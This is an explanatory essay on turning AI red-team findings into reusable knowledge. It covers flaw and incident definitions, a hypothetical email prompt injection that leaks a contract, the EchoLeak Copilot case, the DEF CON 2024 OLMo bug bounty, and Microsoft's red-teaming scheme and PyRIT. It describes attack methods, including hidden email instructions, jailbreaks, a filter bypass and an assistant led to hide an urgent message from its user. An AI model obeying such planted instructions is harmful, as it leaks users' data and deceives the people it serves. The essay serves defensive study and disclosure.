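# How red-team findings about AI systems become reusable knowledge of failure modes

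## What a red-team finding is and what makes it reusable

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an attacker or an unlucky user might. Red-teamers include specialists in law, medicine or national security, as well as crowdworkers and visitors at a hacker conference. Developers also use language models to attack other language models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The name comes from war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy. It passed into computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified systems (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*).

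Suppose a company sells an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. A tester sends that inbox an email that looks like a newsletter but contains instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant follows the instructions and sends details of a confidential contract to an address the tester controls. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an AI system obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found a similar attack, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, give away internal data. Aim Labs named the case EchoLeak, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces its history.

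At this point the tester has a copy of the email, a screenshot and perhaps a guess about why it worked. These become reusable when someone who was not there can use them to check whether another assistant fails the same way, or whether the failure has come back a year later. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates the difference with a spam filter. Everybody expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message leads at most to a small addition to the training data. A report of an easily repeated way to get past the filter is far more useful.

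### Findings, flaws and incidents

A finding is a tester's single observation, with whatever evidence survives. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing that many findings can share, such as an assistant following instructions in text that it should only summarise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the class of attack from each concrete instance when a weakness has no known fix.

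"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Applying their definition requires a document that states the intent and scope, so they want developers to describe both in much more detail than they do now. The leaked contract is a flaw under either definition, and so is a recruitment tool that ranks women's applications lower, even though nobody attacked it.

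A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The definition used by CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also requires that the exploit damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, so many reports of bias fit it badly. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second. The shared definition makes sense because an engineer who asks what could go wrong in the inbox and a security researcher who asks what an attacker could do there will often point to the same set-up.

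An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, but definitions differ on whether the harm must actually have happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. According to the OECD wording quoted by beSpacific, a research blog, a hazard can be an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *FLARE-AI* treats only conditions as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

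A test on a dummy inbox hardly counts as an incident under any of these definitions. But if a stranger sent the same email to a real user and the outgoing message bounced, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard, while advocates of near-miss reporting would call it an incident. Incident totals that combine databases may therefore count different kinds of events.

### From discovery to reuse

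Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes merely for show unless someone tracks the problems, ranks them by risk, acts on them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. For the email, this work has seven stages: record, reproduce, classify, deduplicate, route, repair and retest. The order can vary, since a tester may well warn the company before anyone has classified the finding.

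A usable record holds the email, the user's request, the assistant's full output, the product and model version, the date, the tools the assistant could use and the number of attempts, including failed ones. Much of this goes missing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's name, its version and how the tester accessed it (through a website, say, or another company's product), but most reporting forms ask only for the name or leave the rest to free text. Testers also often don't write down why they think this wording worked when ten others failed.

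Next, someone else tries to reproduce the failure. Pasting the email's text into a chat window does not repeat the test, because the original assistant came across that text while reading mail and could send data out. An engineer who tests it this way can see a harmless summary and close a valid report. An engineer can also wrongly confirm the leak when the assistant only mentions the hidden instructions.

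The way a case is classified determines who will find it later. "Prompt injection" describes the technique, "data leak" the consequence and "excessive permissions" the condition that made it serious, so a taxonomy that allows only one label loses the other two. The public entry for the Copilot case has already changed class. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under command injection, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The copy at GCVE (2025), last updated in November 2026, lists it under the more general heading of injection. Both copies have the same one-sentence description, which does not mention email.

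If forty testers submit similar attack emails, they may have found forty weaknesses or only one. Exact copies are easy to find. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed them from the results of a public competition using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, but changing even a comma changes the hash. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a looser method, meant to find attacks that carry over from one task to another. It turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links attacks whose similarity is above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. This can catch paraphrases, but it can't establish that two attacks rely on the same weakness, and two emails with no wording in common may work for the same reason. Grouping reports incorrectly can hide a second weakness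 behind the first or count one weakness many times.

Then the report has to reach the people it concerns, who include the company that sells the assistant, the developer of the underlying model if that is another firm, and possibly every other company whose assistant reads mail. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so the tester has to write to each. Publishing too early helps attackers, but waiting too long leaves users of other products exposed. Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the advisory and the research came out on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

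The quickest repair is a filter that blocks the tester's phrasing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises caution about such filters because an attacker can rephrase a prompt in endless ways. The post favours limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One such rule, taken from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would make the assistant less capable, but the assistant could not send the contract anywhere even if it obeyed the email.

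Finally, the developer keeps the email as a regression test and reruns it on each new version. A pass may mean that the weakness is gone, or only that a filter now recognises this one email. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily get past it, even if its reported attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) was zero.

### Why the software-bug model fits badly

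People in software security have handled reports this way for about thirty years. The practice relies on assumptions that mostly hold for ordinary programs: the same input produces the same failure, a version number identifies the program, and a programmer can find and change the faulty lines.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how consistently models refuse or answer the same request, and reports an average flip rate of 7.8 per cent at temperature zero and 19.4 per cent at temperature one. A single run put 7.6 per cent of prompts in the wrong class. Even without this randomness, the output can differ between runs because the server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order of the arithmetic. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026),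 only 12 to 58 per cent of responses were identical across runs under those conditions. The verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases, so most of the variation was in wording.

Rarer failures are easier to miss. If the email works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1, that chance is 73 per cent for three tries and 35 per cent for ten, and an engineer needs 29 tries to bring it below 5 per cent. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, which may be enough for a benchmark but is far too few to dismiss a tester's report. It is much better to record that the email worked in 2 of 20 attempts than to record only that it worked.

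The system under test may also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through a programming interface. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model on offer is the one described in its safety documents. The study relied on what outsiders can see, so it does not establish that any particular company swapped a model unannounced. Starting in May 2024, however, DeepSeek served several successive models under the name "deepseek-chat". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of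 harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Using a fixed model version helps somewhat, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that even a fixed version behaved differently in August than in June and had begun to refuse two questions. It recommends recording dates and some reference behaviour alongside the model's name.

So if the email stops working in April, the cause may be a repair, an unannounced change or chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every test with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on one day and failed a safety check the next, and takes this as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure. With only one function and two days, ordinary variation between runs seems just as good an explanation.

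An attack that works on one company's model can also work on another's. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of 41 test behaviours and to models from several developers. In one of their scenarios, an attacker induces an email assistant to hide an urgent message from its user. When several firms' software has the same bug, the usual reason is shared code, but here the researchers suspect a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. They acknowledge that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the figure. Still, a report that names one product may understate how many are affected.

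The last difference is in how the problem can be fixed. In SQL injection, an attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing user input in a way that the database never treats as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can retrain the model, filter its input or restrict what it can do. Each of these reduces the risk, but someone then has to measure by how much.

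Sinha and colleagues caution against overstating the contrast. Conventional security also has problems that cannot be fully fixed, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and practitioners manage them by patching known exploits and adding layers of defence. They conclude that AI red-teaming belongs within conventional security, whereas others want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI. The Copilot case partly supports both views. Microsoft was able to fix the specific flaw, partly because several of the failed safeguards were ordinary software around the model, but prompt injection remained as a failure mode. The fix also removed the evidence because, as Cattell and colleagues observe, outsiders cannot reproduce a problem in a hosted model once the provider has fixed it.

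### Three kinds of public record

What others can learn about a finding then depends on what somebody published. Vulnerability databases give each weakness in a named product an identifier and a short standard description, so users can check whether it affects them. Incident repositories collect real events in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, even if nobody has established the technical cause. Testers and developers also publish reports on their own red-team exercises, but these follow no common standard. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three had led to published, specific examples of the risky behaviour.

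## Hackers' reports on the OLMo language model at DEF CON 2024

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they wrote 200 reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that a panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool, but DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives the total as $7,850, shared by 48 people. AI Village, the community of hackers and data scientists that organised the event, promised in its announcement to publish every report, appeal, prompt and output, and invited people to attack the reporting process as well as the model.

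The same community had helped run a much larger event in 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* counts 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. Participants worked through 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong, and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. The conversations did not carry the developers' names, according to the event's transparency report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints in part. Some developers had also supplied research models with little safety training, and others models with extra filters. Anyone who reads an accepted conversation therefore learns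 that some model failed once, but not which model or how often it fails. The organisers later wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the event had not uncovered any unknown flaws.

### Why the developer had to state its intent first

For 2024 the organisers adopted Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, which depends on the model's stated intent and scope. Testers had to show that OLMo violated its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

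McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, explain why they did not just count vulnerabilities. A model that correctly refuses 99 per cent of the prompts that would draw out toxic text will still produce billions of toxic answers if enough people use it. If each successful prompt were a vulnerability, the operator might have to disclose billions of them, even if they all had one cause. A count of vulnerabilities can also miss harm. Lawyers have filed court briefs containing case law that a chatbot invented. Nobody attacked the chatbot, so there was no vulnerability in the usual sense, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. Whether the model was flawed depends on whether its developer had presented it as fit for legal research.

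Readers can't settle such questions from most model cards, which list benchmark scores without stating intended uses. McGregor, Anoke and Judd ask, for example, whether someone could rely on WildGuard, the institute's safety filter, to replace human moderators of English-language posts in South Africa, which no one can tell from a toxicity score. The two institutes therefore wrote a new card that combined OLMo's benchmark results with a statement of intent. According to this card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard blocked the harmful ones.

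These claims were deliberately too ambitious, to give testers plenty to contradict. So we can learn little from the number of accepted reports about how safe OLMo was compared with other models. A developer who wanted few valid reports could instead write a card with a narrow scope. Cattell and colleagues partly guard against this by letting the scope grow to include common uses the developer did not foresee, and by sending disputes to an independent panel. At DEF CON, testers who disagreed with a rejection could likewise appeal to outside experts.

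The definition also made it unclear how to report some observations. AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, written by a participant, says that OLMo sometimes put seven or eight separate answers in one reply, occasionally with a refusal next to the forbidden content. The behaviour did not clearly violate the card, so the participant added it to a report about something else and later regretted not filing it separately.

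The panel judged each report on significance, evidence and consistency. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, a report was significant if it justified a change to the card or the model. For evidence, the judges wanted to know how many prompts the tester had used, how the tester had chosen them and what the tester had done to them. Consistency concerned whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour. A tester who contradicted an existing benchmark faced a higher standard of proof than one who explored something new. *To Err is AI* instead describes consistency as whether the behaviour violates the documentation, which the rubric puts under significance. Anyone who reuses the ratings would need to know which meaning the judges used.

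### The tools and the log

The organisers planned the event in three months, so they combined existing software. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Safety Institute, supplied a standard format for prompts, results and other details of a test. Crucible, a website from the security start-up Dreadnode, let testers send prompts to OLMo and write up their argument. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, provided the system for sending reports to the panel and returning comments. Testers could also run large batches of prompts from their own code. The organisers had intended Crucible mainly as a warm-up for this batch testing, but most of the accepted reports came through Crucible, which took much less effort to use.

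Together these systems logged every prompt and every output. If a tester tries 300 prompts, gets 12 harmful answers and submits screenshots of only those 12, a panel needs the log to find the other 288 and see that the model doesn't fail every time. When McGregor and colleagues checked samples of the logged data, they found that several reports made arguments the data did not support.

The log did not record which outputs were harmful, because none of the tools let testers mark an answer as harmful or harmless. Testers counted by hand and described the result in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider such marking the most powerful feature they could add. They had tried automatic scoring, but it caused more confusion than it was worth. Farley, one of the participants, may have lost a bounty because the feature was missing. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls that time ran out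 on one of his reports because he had not yet counted the prompts and worked out a score. A researcher using the log later would have to repeat the counting and might classify some answers differently.

### From a striking prompt to a systematic failure

By the middle of the first day, the panel had received a large number of reports that each relied on a single prompt. Many were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why these reports did not impress the judges. If a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, had similarly complained before the event in Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) that one-off reports don't get at why someone was able to break the model.

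The panel responded by raising the bounty from $50 to $500 for a report that justified a change to the card. It also introduced a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges then went back through all the reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. But testers could mass-produce jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if the tester showed a more general failure.

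Reports for the higher bounty now needed at least 20 different prompts. According to Shea-Blymyer's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, they also had to be in English, because the judges had struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The English requirement made judging easier but excluded failures that appear only in other languages, which had been the subject of one of the 21 challenges in 2023.

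An invented example shows why the panel wanted more prompts and not just more runs of the same prompt. Suppose that one prompt gets a harmful answer in 6 of 10 runs. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tries and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* at 0.6 and *n* at 10, the interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. The prompt clearly works fairly often. A thousand more runs would give a more precise figure, but it would still apply only to this prompt.

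Suppose the model card gives a failure rate of 5 per cent for a category of request. A tester draws 200 prompts at random from that category and runs each one once, and 30 fail. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 11 to 21 per cent, while a model that matched its card would fail on about 10 of the 200. This result contradicts the card, and a developer can act on it without caring about any particular prompt. A bounty programme that only requires an attack to work in some minimum share of runs tests only whether that attack is reliable.

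By the same formula, if a tester runs the minimum of 20 prompts and all fail, the interval starts at about 84 per cent, which is enough to contradict a documented rate of 5 per cent. If only 2 of the 20 fail, the interval runs from about 3 to 30 per cent, so the tester has not shown that the card is wrong, even though the observed rate is twice the documented one. With 20 failures in 200 prompts, the interval would be about 7 to 15 per cent and the difference would be clear. Farley similarly concluded from experience that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

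All of this assumes that the tester chose the prompts without knowing which ones would fail. Someone who finds a prompt that works and then writes 199 variations on it has measured how well the variations work, not how the model handles the category. A subtler version of this problem can arise when testers break benchmark results down by group and look for groups that fare worse, as AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged them to do. This is a good way to find leads, but even if a model meets its documented rate for every group, roughly one group in 40 will look significantly worse by chance when the tester uses 95 per cent intervals. The tester should therefore retest any such group with fresh prompts.

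Shea-Blymyer wonders whether a model card should change if it documents a refusal rate of 95 per cent for toxic questions and the model refuses only 90 per cent of those about left-handed people. More data could confirm the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether it matters.

### The security engineer and the policy researcher

McGregor and colleagues follow two participants, whom they identify only by profession. The "security engineer" started with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel would not accept them as sufficient evidence. The $50 bounties eased his frustration until the panel stopped paying them for jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he produced more systematic reports. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

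Farley's account lists the same prizes and the same total, so he is very probably the engineer. When the panel returned an early report, it told him to quote the part of the model card he disputed and to compare the documented failure rate with the one he had observed. He went to the judges' table to ask what a model card was. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning. The 500 outputs show fairly precisely how often each prompt works, but 20 prompts are limited evidence about a whole category of requests. The panel asked for more, and he added more prompts and data on what had worked less well or not at all.

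The panel accepted this version and added a warning to the card that disturbing the text of a malicious request, for example with random characters, could lower the refusal rate from a nominal 90 per cent to between 66 and 72 per cent. This warning is much easier to reuse than a successful prompt, because another developer can apply the same kind of disturbance to other requests and see whether the refusal rate drops.

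The "policy researcher", who had a background in testing neural networks, targeted the model card's claim that OLMo supported all common uses, which presumably included legal advice, instead of targeting the filter. Shea-Blymyer describes a report that matches this one and won the prize for best single submission. He first got OLMo to agree with well-known misreadings of the law, but he had to read every answer closely to be sure it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, which made the answers far easier to judge because any summary of an imaginary law is false. He submitted eight prompts, the panel asked for 20, and he wrote 12 more.

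The panel added a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person. Other documentation from the Allen Institute already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it. The report therefore showed that the model tends to invent laws, and also that a lawyer who reads only the model card could miss the restriction on legal advice.

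### A filter that only asked for a refusal

While reviewing the reports, the judges discovered that the safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system should have returned a fixed refusal. Instead, it sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow, and this made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see the setting, and many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected it.

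The discovery makes the reports harder to interpret. The refusal rate of 66 to 72 per cent applies to OLMo and WildGuard as the organisers had connected them that weekend. Someone who runs the same two models with a fixed refusal might get a higher rate and could wrongly conclude that the developer had repaired the weakness. OLMo without the WildGuard filter might do worse. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers document the performance of the whole system, because small changes in how the parts fit together can push it outside its safe limits. Testers need to record the same information, but they can only record what the developer discloses.

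### How much work the judging took

McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 submissions to a small peer review. To save time, they fully reviewed only the reports that passed a set of quick checks. Most went back to the tester at this first stage because the flaw was not significant enough, most often because the tester had given one example of a known failure mode without showing a systematic problem. Even so, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend and evaluated every report by hand.

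Some decisions required knowledge that a panel of AI researchers would not usually have. The judges consulted legal experts, and at one point had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. They also had to decide what counted as harm, which was difficult because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on why the user wants it, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. AI Village had a similar problem in a trial run for the 2023 event, when Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, as he recalls in its *Generative Red Team Recap*. That trial required about one grader for every five participants.

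The panel was able to handle the reports in 2024 partly because hackers tend to look for similar things. Most submissions described attempts to get past the safety filter. McGregor and colleagues expect a product with a broader audience to attract more varied reports. They suggest that developers who cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting it. This would limit the workload, though people may still use the model for that purpose.

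The panel spent much of its time explaining what a good report looked like, which taught participants skills that the written rules had not. McGregor and colleagues believe that the event would have failed without this coaching. For an online programme, which could not offer the same help, they recommend better instructions, a template for reports and a public list of successful submissions. They also want a reputation system that filters reports by the sender's past success, like the one Bugcrowd uses for its commercial clients. That would cut reviewers' workload, but it could also shut out useful newcomers such as the event's top earner, who, according to DEF CON Franklin, had never heard of model evaluations before he arrived.

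### What the reports changed

McGregor and colleagues report changes only to the documentation. They do not report retraining OLMo or WildGuard, or rerunning the accepted reports on a later version. They say testers found a collection of jailbreaks that the safety programme had not accounted for, and they expect the next versions of both models to benefit. They also argue that the new warning about legal advice substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the mistakes of the lawyers who filed invented cases. The warning did not make OLMo less willing to summarise an imaginary law, so any such reduction depends on users reading the model card. They offer no measurement of the warning's effect.

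If developers add warnings one at a time, every use counts as acceptable until somebody shows that it is unsafe. Developers could instead list the uses they have evidence are safe and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think a combination of the two would probably work best. A law firm could see from a list of supported uses that legal questions weren't covered, even if nobody had tested the model on them, but developers would have to stop advertising their models as good for everything.

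Along with its account of the event, the panel published the original model card, a comparison showing every change to it, and some of the standard replies sent to testers. The panel accepts that publishing flaws also helps attackers, and leaves open how much a developer should disclose and when. In the long run it wants a public database of AI flaws like those for software. Co-author Avijit Ghosh gave a practical reason for one in *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024). He said flaws in products from OpenAI or Google get attention because the companies are famous, but someone who finds a flaw in a small start-up's model has nowhere to disclose it publicly except Twitter. Ghosh, McGregor and Shayne Longpre later worked on the common reporting form that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2026.

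Cattell came to doubt OLMo's model card. He argues in DEF CON Franklin's almanack that the public cannot properly red-team a model while the documents describing its purpose are fragmented and the evaluations behind them are inadequate. He also says that participants wrote better tests than the existing ones for some security topics, though he gives no comparison. When AI Village announced a third event in May 2025, it acknowledged that developers had found the results of the first two hard to use at scale. In 2024 it had also assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's card were accurate, but it had since seen that faulty evaluations could give false assurance, so for the third event it offered bounties to people who could show that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong.

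## Published red-team reports: Microsoft's hundred products and developers' system cards

The hackers at DEF CON worked in public, but most red-teaming happens inside companies, which decide afterwards what to publish. Outsiders depend on occasional papers and on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and known risks.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some products were bare models, and others were applications built around a model, such as assistants and plugins. The team chose five of these operations as case studies to illustrate the paper's lessons, so they show what can go wrong but not how often each kind of failure occurred.

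### Seven fields for one finding

Microsoft's testers describe findings with a common set of fields. The System is the model or complete application under test, and the Actor is the person the tester imitates. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance. Techniques are the methods an attacker uses at each stage, and the Procedure lists the steps to reproduce the attack. The Weakness is whatever in the system made the attack possible, and the Impact is the harm that follows. Where they can, the testers take the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods.

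Bullwinkel and colleagues explain the scheme with an email much like the one that caused the contract leak in the inbox example. A scammer hides an instruction in the email, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The table below applies the scheme's fields to the contract email and to one of the paper's case studies, an application that processes video.

| Field | Hidden-instruction email | Video-processing application |
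|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that reads a user's inbox and can send mail | Application that processes uploaded video with generative AI |
| Actor | Outsider who wants confidential documents | Adversarial user |
| Tactics | Initial access, exfiltration | Reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation |
| Techniques | Cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's term for this kind of prompt injection | Active scanning, then exploiting flaws in a public-facing application |
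| Procedure | Write the fake newsletter, send it, wait for the user to ask for a summary, check the outside address | Scan the services behind the application, upload a crafted file, watch the responses for internal details |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably tell instructions from data, and the assistant can send mail without asking | An outdated component lets a video file trigger requests to internal systems |
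| Impact | The contract reaches the attacker | The attacker gains privileges and possibly access to internal resources |

The scheme has separate fields for technique, weakness and impact, so the email does not have to fit under a single label. It also allows for one attack that exploits several weaknesses and has several impacts.

It also covers failures without an attacker. In one case study, the Actor is a distressed user who talks to a chatbot about depression or self-harm. In another, an average user asks an image generator for a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

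The fields leave out the model's version, the date, the number of attempts and the number of failures. In the image test, the team sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand. The paper prints four of the images but gives no tally. Another team could copy the method but would have nothing to compare its results with.

The Weakness field is much more useful in the video case than in the others because the testers could name a known type of bug, server-side request forgery, and the component that contained it, so an engineer would know where to look. The entries for the other four cases are variations on insufficient safety training, or simply "model bias", which adds little beyond the fact that the model failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge why. When a prompt draws out a harmful answer, the testers may not know how likely it is to do so again,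 they have little insight into why it worked, and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

### One team finds the problem and another fixes it

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. This lets a small group of specialists move from product to product, and the testers do not have to defend the design they are attacking. But the red team learns whether a repair worked only if the product team reports back or asks for another test.

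Of the published cases, only the video case includes a repair. Engineers updated the outdated component and moved it to an isolated environment from which it could not reach the network. In another case, a model that accepts images usually refused dangerous requests in typed text but often complied when the same kind of request was written on a picture. The paper does not report whether anyone fixed this. Microsoft's diagram of the scheme links weaknesses to mitigations, but the case-study form has no line for mitigations.

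The team worked more closely with developers on Phi-3, a family of small language models, using what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. In each cycle, testers attack the model, developers change it, and the testers attack again, and this continues until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. Repeated testing matters because a repair can create a new problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous work by attackers and defenders together may do even better than a single round of red-teaming, but they give no figures for how much each round helped Phi-3.

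An internal team also has a conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues point out that it may never recommend a drastic measure such as blocking a release, while an external team might recommend one but usually can't enforce it. All six exercises in their survey found problematic behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold the model.

### What PyRIT automates

As Microsoft released more AI products, its testers could no longer do everything by hand. They built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework, to automate the repetitive parts. A tester starts with an objective and a prompt, either from a stored collection or newly written. PyRIT can use a language model to vary the prompt and can convert it into other forms, such as encoded text, before sending it to the system being tested. It can also run whole attack strategies, including Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation.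 A scorer, which may be another language model, then judges whether the attack succeeded.

For the inbox assistant, a tester could run hundreds of versions of the email and record the share that caused a leak. This would give an estimate of how likely the failure is, instead of a single screenshot. Bullwinkel and colleagues give such estimates as one reason for testing at scale. A later tester could rerun the same prompts and conversions on a new version of the assistant.

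The estimated success rate depends on the scorer. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models are good enough at simple judgements, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or questions about chemical and biological weapons. In several operations the team had to ask human experts. If a scorer mistakes confident nonsense for a usable answer, running it on ten thousand outputs gives a precise but inaccurate success rate. People still have to decide which risks to look for. The software's developers acknowledge that attackers can use it too, because it is public.

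### Why red-teaming differs from benchmarking

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run to compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming differs from benchmarking because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, it may cause harm that no test set covers yet.

To study persuasion, for example, the testers examined whether a state-of-the-art model could run telephone-style scams. They wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be hurt and described some persuasion techniques. Then they connected the model to software that turns speech into text and text into natural-sounding speech, so that it could hold a conversation. A list of toxic prompts would not have revealed that these parts could be combined. The test showed that the system could be built, but the paper gives no figure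 for how often it would fool someone.

They also argue that the risk depends on where a company uses a model. The same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do much more damage, so one benchmark score can't describe the risk in both.

This argument is convincing about discovering harms, but less convincing about tracking them afterwards. Once testers have found the scam risk, anyone who wants to know whether the next model is better or worse needs a benchmark, which repeats the same test under the same conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that red-team findings can lead to new benchmarks, and other teams at Microsoft run the standard ones. If testers tailor their attacks to each product, their reports also don't show which product is safer.

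### A taxonomy of how agents fail

Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending mail or running code, often over many steps. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of agents' failure modes. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team first catalogued failures from its tests of the company's own agents. Colleagues in research, security and product groups then vetted the categories, and the team also used interviews with outside developers to refine them. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for identifying how a system could fail and what would follow. The analysis covered existing and future agents.

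The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also distinguishes novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones that agents make more likely or more serious. Some failures in messages between agents are novel, for example, while bias is an existing failure. The inbox attack is also an existing failure, because prompt injection affects systems that are not agents too.

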